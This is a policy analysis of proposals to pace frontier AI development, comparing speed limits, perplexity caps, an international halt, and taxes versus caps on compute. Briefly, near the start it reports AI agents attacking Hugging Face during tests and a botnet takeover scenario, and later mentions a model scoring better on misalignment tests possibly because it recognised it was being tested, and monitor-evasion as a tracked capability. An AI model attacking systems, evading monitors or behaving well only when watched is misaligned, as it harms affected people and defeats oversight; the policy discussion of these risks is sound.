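In late 2026, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed several forms of pacing, meaning agreed limits on how fast or how far frontier AI advances, but they chose different things to limit.

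In September, Amodei called for slower AI progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because agents had attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside AI companies, followed by coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. That coordination would include a limit on the rate of unchecked progress.

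A speed limit lets overhang build up unless the underlying stocks slow down too. Suppose effective compute starts at 100 units and could grow sixfold a year, but a rule makes that growth take two years. After two years, developers are allowed to use 600 units but could otherwise use 3,600, a sixfold gap. After four years, the gap is 36-fold.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among five principles for legislation. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But Anthropic did delay pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting model weights, according to 机器之心. At sixfold growth a year, potential effective compute would rise by about 23% in six weeks, so the benefit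 of the delay depends on what researchers accomplish in that time.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes another of Amodei's suggestions, a waiting period. For a set number of days after training, developers would not use a frontier-advancing internal model for AI research. This too limits an activity, but one that adds to a stock of algorithmic knowledge. The new model would add nothing to that stock during the wait, though people and older models could continue their research. Evaluators could use the time to test the new model.

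In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes limiting the level of perplexity that AI models can reach. He argues that developers can compare perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. They would agree not to go below a given level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

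Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not set the first limit. But Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.732. If log-perplexity kept falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.7 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 about four months after it. This is a rough extrapolation from less than a year of rapid progress, but it suggests that developers have little time to agree on a limit above that range.

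Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed setting evolving limits at another level, the capability of superintelligence relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Human ability would then count as a protective stock, and if people lost skills by relying on AI, that would be a reason to tighten the limits.

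Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, but a perplexity score doesn't compare a model with people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also don't say where the first limit would be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers agree on thresholds, but the proposal doesn't constrain anyone until they do.

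### Models with equal loss but different capabilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes Pachocki's data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures:

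| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only within a company. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

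These examples come from the period when companies first combined language models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again. Loss may therefore track capability better now than it did then, but a limit could push developers back towards methods whose gains loss doesn't measure.

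The relationship has been unstable in the other direction too. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026, but its capability scores have not accelerated comparably. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that models differ in how well they use additional output.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could make their loss look worse at little cost, for example by changing the last stage of pretraining or using an objective other than predicting the next piece of text. Customers don't pay for low loss, but a company that lowered its score on a broad capability test might have to sell a worse product. Even figures reported honestly need adjustment. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity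 per piece. He thinks this can be fixed and that most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone could lead developers to put smaller models through heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this might be more dangerous, because flaws in the tasks and rewards can teach models to misbehave. He compared four recent Claude models in automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may explain its better score. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

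Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track models' capability after all training, their ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability and evasion measures would support limits on levels, and the research measure would support a limit on speed. Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models, because companies can use those models for research before releasing them.

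### How much a perplexity limit would slow progress

A perplexity limit leaves developers free to improve reinforcement learning and other later training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress this might allow, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights.

Ivanov measured the perplexity of each model's pretrained version on text published after the model's training data ended. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Ivanov then used a linear equation to predict the finished model's capability score from this perplexity and the model's release date. The coefficient on the date shows how much scores improved over time among models with the same perplexity.

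| Measure | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain at fixed perplexity, index points | 6.9 | 4.8 to 9.0 |
| Yearly gain at the open-weight frontier, index points | 13.3 | 11.6 to 14.9 |
| First gain as a share of the second | 52% | 35% to 75% |

The interval for the frontier gain is 90%, and the other two are 95%. If the central estimate applied to leading developers, a perplexity limit would roughly halve the speed of progress, to about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov notes that this slowdown could still be worthwhile and might even be the right amount.

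The result was similar whether the test text came from websites, computer code or other sources. This is some reassurance about OpenAI's figures, which come only from its own code. Restricting the analysis to one developer changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the resulting margin of error. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine.

The larger uncertainty is whether a trend seen in unrestricted open-weight development would continue at leading companies under a limit. With pretraining capped, those companies would shift researchers and chips to later training, which could raise the share above 52%. But reinforcement learning might produce smaller gains when the underlying model stops improving, which would lower the share. The data can't distinguish between these possibilities because developers trained the 19 models without such a limit.

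### Agreements that also restrict research

If methods keep improving under a cap, one response is to restrict research into better methods as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. The plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction.

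The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI systems.

A limit on training alone would weaken as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, the invented rate used here, a run of 10^24 operations would match a present run of 10^26 after a little over four years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. They cite nuclear and chemical weapons as fields where governments have already restricted research, and they want the restrictions on AI to be as narrow as possible.

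Research is much harder to inspect than large training runs, which require thousands of specialised chips that officials can count. Patel and Han's experiments used a thousandth of the computation at which monitoring would begin. Sixteen chips like the one in the earlier illustration could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about 18 days without anyone's approval. Officials also can't count ideas, and a method discovered before a ban stays useful after the ban begins.

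A ban would also have to define which research is dangerous. A rule about model design would miss most of the gains that Patel and Han attribute to better data, while a rule covering all work on data could restrict a lot of ordinary science and software development. Some safety research uses the same experiments as capability research, so a broad ban could slow the growth of the protective stock as well as the dangerous one.

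Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse and risk exposing sensitive information during inspections. They believe the alternative, a race to superintelligence, carries greater risks, including that of authoritarianism. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that advances in AI could make it less effective.

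Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, and his second choice is a delay before deployment. He argues that pacing has to limit AI research and development, not just the capability of finished models. A cap covering experiments as well as final runs would slow algorithmic progress without officials having to judge which ideas researchers may pursue. It would work best if Davidson's suspicion about scale is correct. If small experiments are enough to find most new methods, the cap would have to be very strict and would restrict many harmless uses of the same chips.

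## Choosing between taxes and caps for a fast-growing AI stock

The usual case for a carbon tax relies on the stock of carbon being very large compared with a year's additions. The stocks behind AI are much younger and grow much faster. Newell and Pizer did not study AI. This report applies their formulas to it below, using invented growth and decay rates.

### A year's additions compared with the stock

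Suppose a stock of AI capacity starts the year at 100 units, loses 10% of them and still grows to 200. That takes 110 new units, so the starting stock is only 0.9 times the year's additions. If damage is ½bS², as in the carbon model, one more unit does 90b of harm a year without the additions and 200b with them. That is an increase of 122%, compared with 3% for carbon.

| Stock | Growth per year | Decay rate δ | Starting stock as a multiple of additions | Rise in marginal damage from the additions |
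|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 2.1% | 0.83% | 34 | 3% |
| AI stock, no longer growing | 0 | 10% | 10 | 11% |
| AI stock, slow growth | 20% | 10% | 3.3 | 33% |
| AI stock, doubling | 100% | 10% | 0.9 | 122% |
| Knowledge, tripling | 200% | 0 | 0.5 | 200% |

The multiple matters because Newell and Pizer found a general case for taxes, at moderate levels of restriction, only for stocks at least twenty times the yearly flow. None of the AI stocks in the table meets that threshold. A stock that loses 10% a year can't exceed ten times its yearly additions unless it is shrinking. Knowledge could eventually reach twenty, but if its multiple were now 0.9 and additions stayed at today's level, that would take about 19 years.

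Their general case for taxes therefore doesn't carry over to AI, and neither does their complaint that the Kyoto Protocol's mild target was inconsistent with a rigid cap. When the stock is young, a government can reasonably want a mild limit now and still prefer to set it as a cap.

But a small stock doesn't prove that a cap is better, because a tax is better if c, the slope of the marginal cost of restriction, is larger than bΩ, and c is unknown for AI. Suppose that the 110 units of AI capacity added in a year raise the lifetime harm from one more unit by $110, more than doubling it. A tax is still better if the most valuable of those units is worth $1,000 more to developers than the least valuable, but a cap is better if the difference is only $60.

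At first, c may be steep, because AI developers need chips, buildings and electricity, which all take time to obtain. Newell and Pizer suspect that taxes do better when costs also depend on capital or knowledge that firms can't expand quickly, because large increases in activity then become steadily more expensive. Over several years developers can obtain more of each input, so c should be flatter for a policy that stays in place longer.

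Weitzman noticed that not knowing c is a reason for caution about taxes. If bΩ = 1, σ² = 4 and c is equally likely to be 0.5 or 8, the cap beats the tax by about 1.9 on average, even though the average c is more than four times bΩ. This excludes the further mistakes a regulator would make in setting the tax rate without knowing c.

### Persistence and the tax on each new unit

The table applies the persistence factor Ω to AI at a 5% discount rate. The last column instead shows the one-off tax that would cover $1 of harm in every year a unit lasts.

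| Decay rate δ | Possible example | Ω, b constant | Ω, b growing 20% a year | Tax per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents in training runs | 1 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 0.2 | Chips that last five years, constant purchases | 2.6 | 3.7 | $4.20 |
| 0.1 | The doubling stock above | 4.4 | 13.5 | $7.00 |
| 0 | Training methods | 21 | No finite value | $21.00 |

The damage slope could steepen over time, for example if companies connect AI systems to more of their equipment. If the slope grows 20% a year and there is no decay (δ = 0), each year's extra damage is 14% larger than the previous year's even after discounting, so the sum grows without limit. A decay rate above about 6.5% makes the sum finite.

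When the sum has no finite value, a cap is better however small b is. The same is true for carbon at very low discount rates. Newell and Pizer considered growth in b of at most 5% a year, reasoning that economic growth limits it. That ceiling may not hold for AI in the next few years, but b cannot grow by 20% a year forever. If it grew that fast for ten years and then stayed constant, Ω would be about 99.

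Self-reinforcement works the same way. If AI's help with research adds a share ρ of the existing stock each year, 1 − δ in the formula becomes 1 − δ + ρ. For knowledge that never decays, the sum then diverges once ρ passes about 2.5%, even if b is constant. So a modest, lasting feedback from AI to AI research would matter more for the choice between taxes and caps than whether chips last five years or seven.

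The tax in the last column is simpler to derive. A unit does $1 of harm in its first year, (1 − δ) dollars in its second, and so on. Discounting and adding these amounts gives

tax per unit added = (1 + r) / (r + δ)

A regulator who mistook a permanent stock for a flow would charge $1 for $21 of harm, and one who made the opposite mistake would charge far too much for an activity that looks harmless. The tax differs from Ω at intermediate decay rates because the extra damage from an overshoot depends on the square of the overshoot, which shrinks faster than the overshoot itself.

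For chips, a government could instead charge $1 a year for each unit still in service. The present value is the same, but the government doesn't have to predict how long chips will last, and owners have a reason to retire them early. Nobody can collect a yearly charge from everyone who has downloaded a model, so a government would have to tax the developer when it publishes the weights, based on a forecast of later harm.

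### Discoveries that make training more valuable

The carbon debate also depended on φ, which measures how far the damage curve shifts for each dollar the cost curve shifts. In the one-period model, a tax does better than a cap only if b/c + 2φ is below 1.

Suppose researchers discover a method that makes every unit of training worth $2 more, this year and in later years. Developers will train more in later years, so the stock will grow larger. If marginal damage rises with the stock, a unit added today will do more lifetime harm than the regulator expected. The value of training and the harm from it rise together, so φ is positive, as it is for carbon.

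The size of φ depends on how long the discovery raises additions. With c = 2, developers under a tax add one extra unit a year. Suppose each extra unit raises the lifetime harm from one of today's units by 20 cents, so b = 0.2. If the extra additions continue for two years, φ is 0.2 and the tax is clearly better, but if they continue for five, φ is 0.5 and the cap is better.

The case for a carbon cap was strong only if shocks were nearly permanent. That assumption fits training methods, which hardly decay, better than it fits a surge in AI investment, which may pass. Secrecy can raise φ further, much as slow diffusion did in Karp and Traeger's model, because a method that one company keeps secret changes only that company's costs this year but adds to everyone's future training if it later leaks.

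A second link arises if the government taxes calculations. In the earlier example, the q-th unit is worth 50 − 2q dollars and each unit does 30 dollars of harm, so a tax of 30 dollars and a cap of ten units both give the best result. If a discovery then makes each calculation 10% more effective, and both value and harm depend on effective compute, the best number falls to 9.1 units, which provide as much effective compute as ten did before. Developers stay at 10 units under the cap and expand to 10.3 under the tax.

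Neither the tax nor the cap is optimal any more, and the tax is further from the optimum, even though the harm from each unit of effective compute is constant and b is therefore zero. A tax on effective compute would fix the problem if the government could measure effective compute.

Some discoveries would make φ negative. For example, a new training method might make models both more useful and easier to control. If it raises the value of a unit by $2 and lowers its harm by $1, φ is −0.5. With c = 2 and flat damage, developers should add 1.5 more units. They add one under the tax and none under the cap, so the tax is better. Methods that only make training cheaper are probably more common, which would make φ positive on average, but nobody has estimated φ for AI.

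### When the catastrophe comes before the next revision

A regulator could respond to all these surprises by revising the tax every year, which strengthened the case for a tax in Hoel and Karp's carbon models. How well that works depends on how much the stock can change between revisions. At the growth rate in the first table, the excess carbon in the air takes about 33 years to double. If an AI stock doubles every year, reviewing its tax annually is like reviewing a carbon tax once every 33 years. To limit the AI stock's growth between reviews to 2.1%, as an annual review does for carbon, the government would have to revise the tax about every 11 days.

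Even with more frequent reviews, a regulator can't undo a catastrophe that happens before the tax is corrected. Suppose the regulator expects a tax to produce a stock of 200 units, but developers reach 250. If each unit adds 0.02 percentage points to the yearly hazard h, the extra 50 units add one percentage point to that year's risk. A higher tax can bring the stock back to 200 and remove the extra risk from later years, but it can't remove the risk people have already run.

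Danger that depends on the increase in the stock is worse in this respect. If the catastrophe happens at an unknown threshold, equally likely to be anywhere between 200 and 1,000 units, raising the stock from 200 to 250 carries a 6% chance of crossing it. Returning to 200 afterward does not undo any of that risk.

This argument weakens the case for relying on later correction, but it doesn't by itself justify a cap. A tax produces undershoots as well as overshoots, and if h rises in proportion to the stock, the two balance on average. A cap does better when h rises more steeply than that. It also does better when the regulator wants the stock to stop at a particular level, because an undershoot in one year doesn't cancel the risk of having passed that level in another.

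Liability, under which a developer pays for damage after it occurs, has a similar weakness. Gans (2024) studies it in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) respond to such proposals by noting that a company can lose no more than it owns, and they point to the excessive risks that banks took before 2008. Liability might work well for a scheduling agent that makes expensive errors. It would deter much less if the damage could exceed the company's value, and not at all if the damage left no court able to award compensation.

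### Taxing chips or taxing computing

The phrase "compute tax" can mean a tax on computing hardware or a tax on the text, images or other output that AI generates. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) class the hardware tax as a tax on capital, which is a stock, and the output tax as a tax on consumption, which is a flow, provided it falls on the final customer. They study how governments can raise money if AI reduces income from work, and they don't try to price catastrophic risk.

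The difference also matters for risk. Suppose a government wants to collect $1,000 a year from a chip that runs 60% of the time. It can charge the owner $1,000 a year for having the chip or about 19 cents for each hour of use. If the owner halves the chip's hours, the hourly tax falls to $500 a year, while the ownership tax stays at $1,000.

| Tax base | Harm it tracks best | Response it encourages |
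|---|---|---|
| Chips held | The capacity for a sudden, dangerous run | Own fewer chips and run them harder |
| Computing done | Accidents and misuse while models are running | Run less, perhaps leaving chips idle |
| Weights published | Misuse that continues after release | Keep models on the developer's own servers |

A tax on chip use suits the temporary harms of training runs and hosted models, but it doesn't reduce overhang, because owners pay nothing on idle chips. A tax on the chips themselves discourages spare capacity, but once an owner has paid it, another dangerous run adds no tax. Neither tax adjusts as algorithms improve, and neither applies to a model run on untaxed equipment.

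Some electricity charges already depend on use, and others on contracted capacity. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use. In Ohio, a tariff requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Utilities can easily measure both use and contracted capacity, but separating the electricity used for AI from the rest of the building's use is harder.

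A tax that is well designed for revenue may do little about risk. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses from a token tax and AI development from a compute tax. Following this advice would leave the training runs that worry people most untaxed. They regard capital taxes as a secondary option for now, but see a larger role for them in a later economy where AI systems own and reinvest much of what they produce.

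### The efficiency case against compute taxes

Public-finance economists have a standard objection to taxing the inputs companies use in production. They argue that a government that wants revenue should let firms produce as efficiently as possible and tax final consumption instead. Diamond and Mirrlees proved a version of this in 1971. Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026) compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

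Albrecht (2026) argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the tax would also raise costs for drug companies, weather services and banks, which all use computing. Data centres are capital, and taxing capital discourages the investment that would make AI cheaper. If investors can easily move their money elsewhere, workers end up bearing much of the tax through lower wages. The tax would also raise only modest revenue, because spending on compute is small relative to the whole economy.

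These are good reasons not to use a compute tax to pay for public services, but they carry less weight against a tax meant to correct a harm. Companies also use coal to make other things, and that doesn't refute the case for taxing carbon. Albrecht accepts that a corrective tax should equal the harm to outsiders, but argues that compute may benefit them instead. Making more chips can help the whole industry learn to make them cheaply, and AI may lead to inventions whose value its makers never capture. If a chip brings outsiders $3 of benefit and $5 of harm, the right tax is $2, and if the figures are reversed, the right policy is a $2 subsidy.

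Albrecht is sceptical of claims that AI is wonderful or deadly, since anyone can assert either. That scepticism is fair, but uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't make zero the best estimate. The right tax may also differ between uses. Ordinary business software could warrant no tax while a frontier training run warrants a high one, which is a reason not to impose a uniform charge on every chip.

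The practical objections are that lawmakers would struggle to define taxable compute and that companies could move abroad. Albrecht asks whether the tax would cover video games or a phone's autocorrect. A threshold that exempts small users would deal with those cases, though companies would then try to stay below it. Companies would need years to relocate existing data centres, but they could build new ones abroad.

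A national cap would face both problems too, so they are reasons against restricting compute in one country but don't favor a cap over a tax. In the United States, a tax has a procedural advantage. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority, while opponents can block most other legislation unless it has a larger majority.

### Regulating without knowing the odds

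Weitzman's formula assumes that the regulator knows the two slopes and how much costs tend to vary. Several economists have asked what a regulator should do when it knows less.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2023) models a new technology that may lead to a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors of the economy will be unable to give the technology up. People become more confident that it won't happen with each year that passes without one. In the paper's numerical example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and if one does, the expected wait is 20 years, so the hazard rate h starts at 1% a year.

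The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and nearly 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when improvement is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because waiting gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie in the future. The model applies only if the technology's annual rate of improvement is below the discount rate, here 4%, so these timetables do not apply to a stock that doubles every year.

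Companies adopt the technology too early because they ignore part of the damage it could cause. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax them before any disaster, at a rate based on h, the chance that a sector can't switch back, and the damage its companies ignore. The tax rises as the technology becomes more capable and falls as people grow more confident that it is safe. A tax after a disaster would change little, because in the model companies already abandon the technology wherever they can.

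The ideal tax differs between sectors, and a government may not know enough to set a separate rate for each. A single rate delays adoption but can't change which sectors adopt the technology first. That is a problem if the most dangerous use is also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a policy that bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to adopt it. Combining this ban with a uniform tax generally works better than either policy alone.

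In that model, everyone learns about the danger at the same speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo instead assume that the developer learns privately as the technology advances, and that the regulator doesn't know what the developer might find out. The policy with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee for taking part and a hard limit on the level of development, with no further tax below that limit. They suggest the number of calculations used in training as one measure of the level. Development is irreversible in their model because people can't unlearn how to build something.

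They want to prevent weak optimism, in which a developer is just confident enough to continue. An invented example, similar to theirs, shows how weak optimism can make a tax fail. Suppose each step of development earns a developer $1 if the technology is safe and costs it $1 if the technology is unsafe. If the technology is unsafe, the rest of society also suffers harm equal, in dollars, to the square of the number of steps.

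A developer who is 51% sure of safety will keep going. After 100 steps, the developer expects to gain $2, while society as a whole expects to lose about $4,900. A tax of 50 cents a step stops this developer but not one who is 76% sure. If that second developer takes 200 steps, society's expected loss is more than $9,000, and it grows with every further step. The tax fails here because its rate is constant. A hard limit or a tax that rises steeply enough can stop the loss from growing.

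Years without a disaster can produce this kind of optimism, since each one makes the technology look a little safer. Steps before the limit are untaxed because a developer who discovers a serious danger will stop voluntarily, and in the model the regulator would also want to stop at that point. If the regulator can learn too, the limit should loosen or tighten with its own beliefs about safety. Evaluators inside AI companies could give the regulator some of the information it needs.

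Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, considers a different gap in the regulator's knowledge. The regulator knows the average harm per unit but not which users cause it, and may choose any schedule of prices. Suppose nine developers use one unit each, a tenth uses eleven, and harm per unit averages $1 across the ten developers. If harm per unit is the same for every developer, total harm is $20. If the largest developer causes all the harm, its harm is $10 per unit and the total is $110, but a tax of $1 per unit would still charge only $20.

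To guard against that case, Kang finds that the best policy is a ceiling on each user, with no tax below it. If the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit than light ones, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. For AI, the largest developers train the most capable models but may also take the most precautions, so it is uncertain whether they do more or less harm per unit than smaller ones.

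Kang applies the same reasoning to Weitzman's problem, where a regulator is uncertain about an industry's costs and the value of restricting it. If the regulator doesn't know how the two are related, the best policy is a fixed quantity, which a government could implement with tradable permits. A price is best if restriction tends to be cheap when it is most valuable. A discovery with a positive φ makes restriction expensive just as it becomes more valuable, which also favours a cap.

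Kang's results and those of Koh and Sanguanmoo both come from judging policies by their worst case, which gives heavy weight to possibilities that may be very unlikely. A regulator with a well-founded view of the odds could do better on average with another policy. Kang also assumes that the regulator knows the average harm. For the most extreme risks from AI, Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100. Even if the theory favours a ceiling, a regulator facing so wide a range may not know where to set it.
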